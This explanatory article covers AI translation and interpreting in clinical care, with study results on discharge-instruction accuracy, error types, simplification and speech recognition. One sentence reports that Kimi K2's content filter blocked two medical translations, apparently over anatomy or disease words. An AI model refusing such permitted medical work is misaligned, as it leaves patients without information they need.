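# Human oversight of AI translation and interpreting in clinical care

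## Care across a language barrier and the tools used in it

In clinical care, AI software translates and interprets medical information between patients and clinicians who do not share a language. Hospitals and clinics use or are testing this software to translate written instructions, interpret conversations, draft clinical notes and handle patients' messages. Human oversight means that people check the software's output, correct it and take responsibility for it.

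In a typical case at Seattle Children's Hospital in 2024, parents who did not read English well took a sick child home with discharge papers in English. The papers explained how to look after the child and which signs meant a return to hospital. Casey Lion, a researcher at the hospital, told Healthcare Brew (*Seattle Children's Hospital may soon pilot AI language translation*, 2024) that staff typically had no time to get a translation before a family left. The hospital sent one by post, but it arrived days later, when families had "already gotten through the scariest, most critical period."

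Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) report in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* that professional translation of discharge instructions can take 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances but more commonly takes several days. Davis, Rosenberg and colleagues found that different children's hospitals face similar obstacles.

Many patients never get a translation. Austad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions*, examined 200 discharges from one New England hospital between 2017 and 2022, half of them of patients who preferred a language other than English. Eight of those 100 patients received instructions in their own language. Four of the eight spoke Spanish, and none of the 20 patients whose language was outside the hospital's four most common received translated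 instructions. *Unveiling the gaps* reports better emergency department figures, with 55% of patients who preferred another language getting written instructions in it, compared with 99% of English speakers. But the instructions included when to come back for only 61% of patients who preferred another language, compared with 91% of English speakers.

### Scale and measured harm

Language-discordant care is care in which patient and clinician do not share a language well enough to communicate safely. In the United States about 25 million people, roughly 8% of the population, speak English less than "very well", the broad census category on which most American research relies. Speaking another language at home is a poor indicator of who falls into this category. In the 2025 figures from USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home*, 85.2% of people who spoke Hindi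 at home also spoke English very well, but only 44.4% of those who spoke Vietnamese did.

How the language barrier affects health is harder to measure than how large the barrier is. *Association between language discordance and unplanned hospital readmissions or emergency department revisits* (Chu, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 49 studies, 36 of them American, and pooled those with comparable outcomes. Adults who preferred a language other than the dominant one had 11% higher odds of being readmitted to hospital within about a month (odds ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.18) and 7% higher odds of an unplanned emergency visit within 30 days. For children whose parents did not share the clinicians' language, the odds of a return to the emergency department were 12% higher within 72 hours and 2% higher within a week. These effects are modest. If 15 of every 100 patients who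 shared the hospital's language were readmitted, an odds ratio of 1.11 would mean about 16.4 of every 100 in the other group.

Chu and colleagues found no significant excess of readmissions among patients with a language barrier when researchers had provided interpreting or verified its use (odds ratio 0.90, interval 0.77 to 1.05). The odds of readmission were 14% higher when nobody had recorded whether patients got an interpreter. This difference is consistent with interpreting preventing readmissions, but the first figure is based on four estimates from only two studies, and hospitals that keep track of interpreters may differ from others in many ways.

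The headline number may also be too low or too high. Most of the 49 studies identified language discordance from a patient's stated primary or preferred language, and only two tested proficiency. Some patients counted as facing a barrier therefore probably faced none, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. But language is also associated with income, migration status and race, which affect care themselves and could make the effect look larger. *Association of Language Barriers With Perioperative and Surgical Outcomes*, a systematic review of surgical patients, reports that most of its studies found no link between limited English and readmission. The evidence supports a small average association, but how much of it is causal is still unsettled.

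### Translators, interpreters and untrained helpers

A translator converts written text, while an interpreter converts speech or signing as people communicate and can't look up a term and come back to it. A *qualified* translator or interpreter has demonstrated skill in both languages, knows the specialist vocabulary and follows a code of professional ethics.

Below that level, the terms are less precise. *Medical Interpreting Services for Refugees in Canada* describes the grades used in a Canadian national guide. An *ad hoc* interpreter is an untrained relative, friend, staff member or volunteer. An accredited interpreter has passed one organisation's screening. A professional interpreter has appropriate training and experience, and a certified one has also passed rigorous testing by a professional body. Bilingual staff can fall anywhere on this scale. A doctor fluent in the patient's language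 removes the barrier, while a bilingual nurse who interprets without training is an ad hoc interpreter.

When no professional interpreter is available, relatives interpret because they are already in the room. According to *Nurses' Experiences of Working With Healthcare Interpreters*, slow booking and a lack of interpreters led many nurses to rely on family when they needed to communicate at once. Most hospital policies discourage this because a relative may hear things the patient would rather keep private and may change the balance of power in the consultation. According to the same review, few studies have shown harm from family interpreting, and a growing literature supports a role for it. Sometimes a child interprets for the family, which researchers call language brokering.

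Some patients get no interpreter at all. *Linguistic Barriers in U.S. Neuropsychological Assessment* cites figures from around 1995, when professionals interpreted in 15% of medical encounters with patients who had limited English, ad hoc interpreters in 39%, and nobody in 46%. Practice has improved since, though one study in the review *Understanding how language barriers in the paediatric emergency care setting influences safety* found that 31% of discharge conversations still took place without an interpreter. Staff also use machine translation. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 2,520 public service professionals in the United Kingdom. A third had used machine translation at work, mostly in health and social care, and few had any training in it. Those who used it often did so on their own devices,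 with public tools such as Google Translate or ChatGPT.

### How often people get it wrong

AI interpreting has to be judged against human interpreting, which is less accurate than many people would guess. Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues (2015), in *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance*, recorded 32 visits by Spanish-speaking patients to a public clinic in Northern California in 2005. Coders who did not know which kind of interpreter was present divided the transcripts into stretches of continuous speech and marked each as accurate or as one of six kinds of error. Doctors then rated how much each error could affect care.

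Ad hoc interpreters made an error in 54% of the stretches of speech, compared with 25% for professionals in person and 23% for professionals by video. Ad hoc interpreters left something out in 33% of stretches, and professionals did so in 16%. In another 16%, ad hoc interpreters answered a question themselves instead of passing it on, which professionals did about 1% of the time. Based on the paper's counts, there were roughly 64 errors per visit with an ad hoc interpreter, 26 with a professional in person and 19 with a professional by video.

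Most of these errors were harmless, but the doctors rated 7.1% as moderately or highly significant. That share did not differ reliably between the groups, though the sample included only five ad hoc visits. In one serious error, a physician told a patient to take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter said every four, which could mean six grams of the drug a day instead of four. In another, a patient said that his chest did not hurt but he could not breathe, and the clinician heard that he had chest pain.

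Clinicians did not seem to notice the difference in quality. When asked right after the visit, they rated the interpreting of untrained helpers no lower than that of professionals.

*Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* summarises an earlier study by Flores and colleagues that also included visits with no interpreter. Across 57 visits to children's emergency departments in Massachusetts, 12% of professional interpreters' errors had potential clinical consequences, compared with 22% for ad hoc interpreters and 20% where there was no interpreter. By this measure, using an untrained interpreter was no better than having none, but the measure doesn't account for how many errors each group made. Among professionals with more than 100 hours of training, the share was only 2%.

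Professional translators, who have time to revise, also make mistakes. Martos and colleagues had other professionals grade translations of 148 short sections from real discharge instructions, without telling them who or what had produced each one. They counted an error as clinically impactful if it could delay, impair or harm care. The human translations contained such an error in 7% of sections in Spanish, 13% in Somali, 14% in Vietnamese and 20% in Chinese. These percentages can't be compared directly with the interpreting figures, which count stretches of speech or individual errors rather than sections of 30 to 80 words.

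The fair comparison for an AI tool depends on what would happen without it. Software that makes more errors than a trained interpreter may still do better than a relative who leaves out a third of the conversation. That argument fails where the software replaced a professional interpreter who was available by video.

### How the software works

Machine translation comes in two main kinds. A dedicated translation model does nothing else. Its developers train it on a very large number of sentence pairs, each a sentence and its translation, and adjust the model until it gives the human version a high probability. In use, the software splits the source text into words and pieces of words, represents each as a list of numbers that depends on its context, and builds the translation one piece at a time. For a source text *x* and a translation made of pieces *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, it works with the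 product

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

and looks for a sequence that makes this product large.

A large language model (LLM) also produces text piece by piece, but it learns from a much wider body of writing, most of it not paired with translations, and further training makes it follow instructions for many tasks, including translation. A clinician can ask it for a translation in plain words for a worried parent, which a dedicated model usually cannot provide. However, its output is less predictable and may contain additions or simplifications that nobody requested. When Seattle Children's compared the two kinds of model, its language staff preferred the dedicated one, but theyreviewed only two documents per language, so their preference is weak evidence about quality. The hospital's informatics leaders feared LLM hallucinations, which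 are plausible statements with no basis in the source.

A simple machine interpreter runs speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis in sequence. Speech recognition turns sound into text by measuring the frequencies in very short slices of a recording and computing which words most probably produced them. Speech synthesis generates a voice from the translated text. Some systems instead translate speech directly into speech, without a text stage.

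Briva-Iglesias (2026) stresses in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* that every added step can introduce errors. If three steps each handled 95% of sentences correctly and failed independently, about 86% of sentences would come through intact. A later step also cannot detect what an earlier one lost. If the speech recogniser drops the "no" from "no chest pain", even a perfect translation of its output will report chest pain.

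None of these tools has a separate check that its output is correct. A wrong word can be very probable if it fits the sentence around it. In the Seattle study, one grammatical translation told parents to make sure the "test tube" was in the right place before each feeding, where the original meant a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach. Carpuat and colleagues report that awkward wording lowers readers' trust more than wrong meaning does, even though wrong meaning is more likely to mislead them. Readers therefore trust fluent translations too much, especially when they cannot read the original.

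### Why some languages fare worse

Translation models learn from existing text, and there is far more of it in Spanish than in Somali. A hospital that tries to adapt a model to its own vocabulary faces the same imbalance. Seattle Children's had 1,917 professionally translated documents in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese, and the vendor had not enabled the option for Somali. Having more documents didn't guarantee a better result, since staff judged that only the Vietnamese output improved. The finished tool came closest to professional quality in Spanish and did worst in Somali.

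Data is only part of the explanation. Martos and colleagues point out that machine translation also does worse between languages with very different sentence structure, such as English and Chinese. *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) attributes weak results for Russian in one study to clinicians' long sentences with many clauses, rather than to a scarcity of Russian data. Accent and dialect cause further problems in speech, and Briva-Iglesias cites research that found racial disparities in speech recognition, including in conversations between patients and nurses.

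Errors may fall most heavily on refugee, migrant and Indigenous communities, who are more likely to speak languages that models handle badly. Hospitals are also probably less likely to have staff who can read the output in these languages and object to mistakes.

### Four uses, and who could notice a mistake

Translating documents is the oldest and best-studied clinical use of AI translation. The clinician can read the English original and the patient can read the translation, but neither can compare the two. There is usually time for a bilingual reviewer to do this before the patient receives the document.

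Machine interpreting, the live conversion of speech by software, has to keep pace with the conversation. Each speaker hears only one side in a language they understand. They may notice an error if an answer makes no sense, but not if it is wrong and plausible. Even with a human interpreter present, the clinicians in the 2005 recordings missed a good deal.

Errors can be hard to spot in notes drafted by an ambient scribe, which is software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. If the patient spoke Vietnamese, the clinician can check the draft only against what the human or machine interpreter passed on, even though it is in the clinician's own language and looks easy to check. The patient knows what was said but may be unable to read the note.

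The newest use is the agent-style workflow, in which AI performs several steps with little human input between them. For a message sent through a patient portal, it might identify the language, translate the text, judge its urgency, look up the patient's medicines, draft a reply and send the case to a department. Briva-Iglesias warns that users may think such a system only translates when it has also begun to summarise and prioritise. If the first translation omits a symptom, staff see a well-written English message without it and the patient sees a fluent reply, so perhaps neither has the information needed to notice the omission.

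## Machine translation of written instructions

At the end of a visit, a clinician puts together discharge instructions in English, and much of the text is stock wording. Of the 34 instructions that Martos and colleagues took from a year of discharges at Seattle Children's Hospital, 27 came from templates, six were free text and one mixed the two. They ranged from 76 to 1,177 words. The clinician, or a program built into the hospital's record system, sends the text to translation software, which returns a translation within seconds. The patient is the first person to read it unless a bilingual colleague reads it beforehand.

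Some errors start in the English text, where clinicians mistype words, abbreviate them or use everyday words in special senses. English-speaking readers correct for this without noticing, but software may not. The clearest examples come from an older version of Google Translate. In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) used it to translate 100 free-text emergency department instructions, and bilingual translators then put the results back into English. One clinician had typed "low back stain" for "low back strain", and the Spanish version referred to a patch on the back. "ED", for emergency department, became "education department" in Chinese. A spelling or grammar mistake multiplied the odds of a wrong translation by 2.6 in both languages.

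Those 2019 results are no guide to how often current software fails, but later tests have turned up the same kinds of error.

### How a translation goes wrong

Omissions are perhaps the hardest errors to notice, because a page with a sentence missing can still read well. An asthma plan in the Seattle sample described a "yellow zone" in which the child doesn't feel good and needs rescue medicines as well as the usual ones. The translation kept the description of not feeling good but left out the medicines, so a parent would recognise the symptom and find no advice on what to do.

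Software can also pick the wrong sense of a word. In one case from Seattle, a nasogastric tube became a "test tube". In another, a family asking what to expect after surgery would have read "changes in poetry" instead of "changes in sensation". The family would have known that something was wrong, though not what, but a plausible mistake gives no such warning. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested three public tools as they stood in September 2024. In an instruction about vaginal bleeding in pregnancy, Google Translate turned "dates" into the Albanian word for appointments. ChatGPT-4 left "fetal" out of "fetal heart rate", so a pregnant woman might have thought the heart rate was her own.

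Machine translation can reverse an instruction by getting the sense of a word wrong. In the most dangerous case in the 2019 study, a clinician told a patient to "hold the kidney medicine", meaning to stop taking it for now, until they could talk to their kidney specialist. In Spanish the instruction became to keep the medicine, and in Chinese to keep taking it. The clinicians who rated the errors judged both potentially life-threatening. The English sentence contains no "not", so a check that only looked for missing negatives would have missed both errors.

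Machine translation also garbles doses and times. One clinician had typed three prescriptions in a row with little punctuation. The Chinese version omitted the name Valium, leaving "every 8 hours take 5 mg muscle spasm", and made the instructions to wear lidocaine patches for 12 hours and then remove them for 12 unintelligible. In another case, the patient was supposed to see the family doctor the next day for refills and seek immediate care for confusion or severe abdominal pain. The Chinese version merged the two instructions, so confusion and severe pain became reasons to see the family doctor the next day.

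Newer software also has these faults. In 2026, researchers at the University of Colorado compared automatic quality scores with clinicians' reading of LLM-translated Spanish discharge instructions. *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Lammert, 2026) reports that the scores frequently missed wrong medication instructions, absent return precautions (the symptoms that should bring a patient back) and errors of negation and urgency.

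An accurate translation can also be unhelpful. The reviewers in Wu and colleagues' study wanted the names of medicines left in English, because patients need to recognise them at an American pharmacy. They also objected to abbreviations, such as "PCP" (primary care physician), which some tools kept in English. Google Translate replaced one English abbreviation for a diagnosis with the correct Portuguese one, which Brazilian patients would not have recognised either.

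### The Seattle comparison

Martos and colleagues measured how often such errors occur in translations of instructions that a hospital had issued, comparing Microsoft's Azure AI Translator with professional translators. Azure AI Translator is a dedicated translation model, not an LLM, so the study is not evidence about ChatGPT.

The software and a professional translation company each translated all 34 instructions into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. Two other professional translators per language scored the translations blind, in 148 short sections, with the English alongside. They practised together on six instructions and settled their disagreements, then each scored about half the material. The same person scored both versions of each section, but never consecutively, so a strict scorer would have been equally strict with both.

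Each section received four marks from 1 to 5. Fluency covered clarity, grammar and vocabulary. Adequacy covered accuracy, completeness and fit with the context, and meaning covered whether the translation kept the substance and connotations. The fourth mark was for the severity of errors. Marks from 1 (harm to the patient) to 3 (delayed care) counted as clinically impactful, and a 4 meant the effect was unclear, as when "lethargy" became "excessive sleeping". When a translator was unsure, two paediatricians decided.

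The main test was whether the software was non-inferior to professional translators, meaning not worse by more than an agreed margin. The researchers set this margin at 0.2 points with the hospital's language staff. The software passed if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the professional mean minus the AI mean was below 0.2. In Spanish, the difference in adequacy was 0.08 (interval −0.02 to 0.19), so the software passed. The difference in meaning was also 0.08, but its interval reached 0.20, so the software narrowly failed. It passed on severity and clearly failed on fluency, scoring 3.82 against the professionals' 4.20. In the other three languages, it failed on every measure.

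| Language | Sections with a clinically impactful error, of 148: AI | Professional | Whole instructions with at least one, of 34: AI | Professional | Gap in meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0.08 |
| Chinese | 77 | 29 | 30 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Vietnamese | 60 | 20 | 28 | 13 | 0.59 |
| Somali | 136 | 19 | 33 | 11 | 1.97 |

Families take home whole instructions, so the figures for whole instructions matter more than most accounts of the study suggest. In Spanish, the software and the professionals each made errors in ten sections, but the software's errors were spread over eight instructions and the professionals' over four. That difference could easily be chance, and 34 instructions are too few to tell. The Somali output was close to useless, with an impactful error in 92% of sections.

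The scorers judged that 20 of the 34 professional Chinese translations contained a clinically impactful error. Either the company's work was poor or the scorers set a low threshold for calling an error impactful. If the threshold was low, the 77 Chinese sections also overstate the absolute danger, though the gap between software and professionals would remain.

The authors caution that awkward phrasing may have revealed which versions came from the software, which could have biased the scorers against it. They also note that because each language had its own scorers, comparisons within a language are more reliable than comparisons between languages, such as Vietnamese and Chinese.

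### Tests of large language models

LLMs have done well in Spanish. Ray, Kats and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish*, took 20 sets of personalised instructions from real children's visits, which professionals had translated in 2023, and had GPT-4o translate them on 2 August 2024. Three independent medical translators scored both versions out of 100 with Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a framework that classifies errors by type and seriousness. The average scores differed by 1.6 points (90% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.5), within the 5-point margin the researchers had set beforehand for equivalence. GPT-4o made fewer mistranslations than the professionals, and the raters preferred its version 52% of the time, close to an even split.

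In a second Spanish test, AI translated clinicians' free text well. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, 2026) describes how a Boston hospital used Claude Sonnet 3.5, with a prompt that staff had refined over several rounds, to translate 100 free-text instructions from the second half of 2024. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified interpreters gave the translations average marks between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5. They flagged one translation for its word for concussion, but on review accepted it as a regional variant. The raters had no professional translations for comparison, so it is unknown how a human translator would have scored.

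The results for Chinese are better than those from Seattle, and the results for Russian are mixed. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency department instructions. Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese but did less well in Russian. ChatGPT-4 was generally more accurate, and Kong and colleagues reported a potential for clinical harm of 6% or less. Khoong gives more exact figures for Chinese in *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate*, an earlier conference abstract apparently from the same project. Across 50 real instructions, GPT translated 94.6% of sentences accurately and Google Translate 89.5%.

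Even if 94.6% of sentences are translated accurately, a seven-sentence instruction would have about a one in three chance of containing at least one inaccurate sentence, assuming errors are independent (1 − 0.946⁷ ≈ 0.32). Most inaccuracies are harmless, but the patient cannot tell which ones.

Wu and colleagues used ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate to translate four short instructions, which emergency physicians had written for the study, into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79 out of 5, Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. The tools clearly differed only in Albanian, where ChatGPT-4 scored 3.75 and Google Translate 3.19. The reviewers found potential harm in two Albanian instructions and one Portuguese instruction from both Copilot and Google Translate, and none in ChatGPT-4's translations.

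That zero is based on 12 short translations. A tool that produced a harmful error in 22% of documents would still produce none in 12 documents about 5% of the time. The result also depends heavily on what counts as harm. The reviewers recorded that ChatGPT-4 had mistranslated the diagnosis in two of the four Albanian instructions and dropped the word "fetal" in another, but they rated none of these errors as dangerous.

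### Languages with less text to learn from

A 2024 test summarised by the American Academy of Pediatrics suggests that machine translation is still less accurate for some less common languages than for Spanish. ChatGPT and Google Translate made about as few clinically significant errors as professional translators when translating 20 standard discharge instructions into Spanish and Portuguese, but they made more in Haitian Creole.

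Results for the newest models are more hopeful. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) tested the versions of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 available in late 2025. The models translated 22 documents into eight languages and back into English, and software scored how close in meaning the result was to the original, with 1 as a perfect match. Scores were 0.955 for Haitian Creole, 0.954 for Spanish and 0.950 for Tagalog. Model averages ranged from 0.921 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.987 for Claude Opus 4.5.

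This is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because no person rated the translations. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scores can miss an invented dose or a "do not take" that has become "take". They add that failing to detect a difference between languages does not prove there is none. In a separate comparison, machine translations in the less common languages matched professional translations less closely than those in the more common languages did (0.837 against 0.879 on another automatic scale).

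The documents were also easier to translate than text typed by a clinician. Half were vaccine information sheets from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and half were American Cancer Society leaflets. All were edited, public and already available in professional translation, so the models may have been trained on those translations. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the order of the sentences and repeated the evaluation. Scores did not change significantly in 83% of the combinations of model and language, though Claude Opus 4.5's Tagalog score fell by 6%. Shuffling would reveal whether a model had memorised whole documents, but it leaves each sentence intact, so a model that had memorised individual sentences could still score well.

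Kimi K2's content filter blocked two of the 704 translations in this study, probably because of words for anatomy or disease.

Human raters still find machine translation worse than human translation in smaller languages. *Labadain-MedQA* (November 2026), which covers Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste, reports average ratings across 100 medical texts. Human translations scored 4.53 for medical accuracy and 4.33 for fluency, while LLM translations scored 4.18 and 3.86. The texts were translated to build training data and were not patients' instructions. But the result is consistent with a small test at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, where the emergency physician Jue (2026) found nonsensical phrases and invented words when ChatGPT and Google Translate handled Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali.

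Among the models these studies identify by version, the newest date from late 2025, a year older than what a clinic could use in December 2026. Current models probably do better, but the earlier ones performed poorly in Somali and similar languages, and the published tests with human raters do not show whether the improvement is enough.

### Why the studies disagree

Results conflict most for Chinese. Seattle's software did far worse than professionals, but *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), a conference abstract from May, reports better results for Google Translate and GPT-4o. It covers 53 real instructions of 100 to 500 words, with their spelling and grammar errors left in. Blinded raters judged both tools non-inferior to professionals on all four measures in Chinese, and on everything except fluency in Spanish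 and Brazilian Portuguese. Clinically significant errors were no more frequent in the machine translations, which raters often mistook for professional work.

The studies' different margins do not explain the Seattle result for Chinese, which would be the same under the abstract's margin of 0.5 points as under Seattle's 0.2. The smallest gap for Chinese, in adequacy, had an interval of 0.34 to 0.64, which extends past 0.5, and the other three intervals lay entirely above 0.5.

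The kind of model can't be the whole explanation either. GPT-4o is an LLM and may be better at Chinese than Azure's translator, but Google Translate, which has traditionally used a dedicated translation model, also passed.

The human comparison may matter more. According to the abstract, professional medical interpreters supplied the standard that the software had to match. Interpreting and translating are different skills, and interpreters' written work might be easier to equal than a translation company's. Professional translations can also differ in how they are made. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, ordered reference translations from a certified company, which told them that the Arabic version had begun as an AI draft that a translator then reviewed. The international standard for translation services permits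 this. Comparing software with such a reference partly compares it with other software. Hospitals could also have people correct machine drafts, an approach that Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) tested with GPT-4o in six languages in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*.

Differences in who rated the translations and how harm was defined explain some of the remaining variation. Martos and colleagues suggest that professional translators are more discerning than the bilingual doctors and volunteers in some earlier studies. They also counted any error that could delay care, in sections that might contain several sentences. Khoong and colleagues had clinicians rate single sentences and counted only clinically significant or life-threatening potential harm, using the rating scale from the 2015 interpreting study by Nápoles and colleagues. They found potentially serious errors in 8% of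 Chinese sentences. If errors occurred independently, about 28% of four-sentence passages would contain at least one. How researchers count errors could therefore account for much of the gap between a 6% harm rate and a 52% one.

In Seattle, 41% of machine-translated Vietnamese sections had an impactful error. Wu and colleagues found no potential harm in Vietnamese from any tool, but a single translator judged all 12 versions and left no specific comments. The instructions may have been easy to translate, the tools may have been better, or the reviewer may have been lenient. Without a second reviewer, the study cannot show which.

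Results also vary with the type of text, though not always as expected. Clinicians' typing errors caused errors in the 2019 version of Google Translate, and in the later abstract Khoong again links Google Translate's mistakes to grammar anomalies and to sentences about when to return. Yet GPT-4o matched professionals in the 2026 abstract with the typing errors left in, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 got almost perfect marks on free text. LLMs may be better at inferring what a clinician meant to type. That would be an advantage, but it comes from the same tendency to fill gaps that worried Seattle's informatics leaders.

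Finally, an average can hide a rare but dangerous error. If 19 translations are excellent and one tells a patient to keep taking a medicine that is damaging the kidneys, the average over all 20 barely changes. Ray and colleagues show that GPT-4o's Spanish translations were about as good as professional ones overall. Their sample of 20 documents was too small to show how often it makes a dangerous mistake, and they still consider human review essential.

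The evidence for Spanish is fairly strong. Four tests with different systems, hospitals and raters all found machine translation close to professional quality or nearly free of serious errors. For Chinese, a hospital could reasonably expect anything from Seattle's result to parity with professional translation, depending on its system and documents.

### Rewriting in plain language

An LLM can translate a discharge summary and simplify it in the same step, which is attractive for patients who struggle with medical vocabulary. A translation should keep everything, but simplifying requires leaving things out, so an omission may be a mistake or exactly what the reader needed. Only a person who knows the case can tell which. Readability formulas can't be used to identify harmful omissions because they mostly measure the length of sentences and words, and a text can score better after losing its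 most important warning.

Early results were poor. *The quality and safety of using generative AI* describes a test in which GPT-3.5 wrote patient instructions from 100 hospital discharge summaries. In 18% of them, the tool caused potentially harmful safety problems. It hallucinated in 6% and introduced new medications in 3%. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so those rates should not be applied to current models. However, Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (November 2026) reported on a study from the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid in which language models still oversimplified medical reports, invented clinical details and produced incoherent text.

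Translating and simplifying a text in one step makes errors harder to trace. *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* (2026) used a single prompt to have three models turn five breast imaging reports into patient-friendly Arabic. Blinded experts rated Gemini highest, with DeepSeek close behind and ChatGPT lower. The paper warns of errors in which breast is affected, in measurements and in the recommended next step, and calls for a radiologist to review every translation. If the Arabic version leaves out the size of a lump, a reader can't tell from the page whether the model lost the number in translation or dropped it as too technical.

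Splitting the work into two steps would help. The model first simplifies the report in English, and software translates it only after the clinician has read and corrected that version. The clinician can then check the first step in a language they read, and the translator, human or machine, starts from shorter, clearer sentences.

An Italian study is testing the first half of such a process with patients. Pelizzari, Savardi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, plan to enrol 200 adults from kidney and heart units in Brescia. The system writes a simpler document to supplement the discharge report, using the report, a transcript of the discharge conversation and a score for how well the patient handles health information. The treating physician rates each document as suitable, suitable after minor corrections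 or unsuitable, and the hospital withholds the unsuitable ones. Physicians also record the types of error, including omissions, hallucinations and contradictions with the source. Data collection began on 29 May 2026, and there are no results yet. Participants must have adequate Italian, so the study will not show how the documents work for patients across a language barrier.

### Whether patients understand and act

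None of the translation tests above had patients read the translations. The raters were translators, interpreters and doctors, most of whom had the English text available. A parent reads the translation alone at home and has to decide whether a sick child's fever means another trip to hospital.

Scores for a translated text can overstate or understate the risk to the reader. A parent who reads "changes in poetry" may realise that the page is faulty and telephone the ward, and so loses only some time. A faithful translation of a difficult English sentence is still difficult to understand. Pelizzari and colleagues cite studies from several inpatient settings in which most patients failed to fully understand at least one critical element of their discharge report, most often the medicines or the reasons to return. Translation alone would not solve that problem. Local vocabulary also matters.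 Reviewers accepted the disputed Spanish word for concussion, but nobody asked a patient what it meant.

Yanjun Gao, one of the Colorado researchers, told Lammert that an instruction succeeds if patients can "understand it, trust it, and act on it correctly." Researchers could measure most of that directly. They could ask a parent to explain in their own words which medicine to give and when to come back, or watch the parent measure out a dose. They could then follow the family for a few weeks and record the doses given, appointments kept and return visits. With enough families, they could compare a machine translation with a professional one that arrives days later, which is the choice many hospitals face.

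Until such studies exist, one argument for using unreviewed translations is what can happen to patients who get no translation. Kurtzman, writing for the University of California about the 2019 research, describes a patient with a neck injury who left an emergency department with a cervical collar and instructions in English. The patient later came back carrying both, knowing that the papers were important but not that the collar was supposed to be worn. Elaine Khoong, who led that research, argued that patients would be worse off with no written translation. Her team advised clinicians to show patients the translation while an interpreter relays the spoken instructions, so that patients can point out anything that doesn't match. They also advised giving patients the English version, so that a relative who reads English can compare the two.

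Khoong's argument is strong for Spanish, where that patient would have learned from even a mediocre translation to wear the collar. It is much weaker for languages where the software fails as badly as Azure's did in Somali. A family that cannot read an English page knows it needs help and may ask someone, but it may not ask if it is given a Somali page that leaves out the rescue medicine.

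## Machine interpreting of spoken conversations

A parent who doubts a written translation can show it to a relative the next day, but a spoken translation is gone once the phone has played it. The clinician's next question also often depends on the previous answer. Machine interpreting therefore has to be right the first time or make only errors that one of the speakers notices.

### From one voice to the other

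LingualAI, an app built at the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston, records speech, transcribes it, cleans up the transcript, translates it and reads the translation aloud. Direct speech translation, which *MCAT* (2025) contrasts with such pipelines, uses no transcript, so transcription errors cannot carry over into the translation, but the speaker also has no transcript to check. For medical dialogue, the older pipeline design still seems to work better. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), human judges preferred a pipeline with separate recognition, translation and speech synthesis 70% of the time.

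Machine interpreting can go wrong at the recording stage. In *Using Voice-to-Voice Machine Translation to Overcome Language Barriers in Clinical Communication*, Hudelson and Chappuis (2024) watched clinicians and patients in Geneva use a phone app. People sometimes forgot to tap the microphone or began talking before it was on, so the app received only part of a sentence. Background noise can also hide words, and when two people talk at once, the app may present a relative's remark as the patient's. If the screen shows a transcript, speakers who can read it can see that something is missing.

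Accent and hesitation cause most trouble in speech recognition. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) tested a current open-source system on recordings of 13 men with non-standard British accents. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. The most common error was a wrong word, usually one that sounded similar to the right one. Most wrong words changed the meaning, but many made no sense in context, which gives a reader a chance to catch them.

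Very short answers are a particular risk because a decision may depend on one syllable. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), written by the developers of a telephone assistant for patients, describes how speech recognition can turn the Spanish "sí" (yes) into the letter "C" or the English word "see", which may lead the system to record the wrong confirmation. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025), on clinical speech in Indian languages, cites research in which software recognised phone and video conversations much less accurately than text read aloud, with especially high error rates for replies such as "Mmm" and "Okay". Patients often answer questions about pain with such replies.

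People also hesitate and correct themselves. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites a finding that Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recognition model, transcribed only 56% of disfluent words correctly. These errors can cause harm when half of a self-correction is lost, though a missing "um" is harmless.

Developers usually summarise such mistakes as a word error rate, which is the number of words substituted (*S*), deleted (*D*) and inserted (*I*), divided by the number of words spoken (*N*):

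WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

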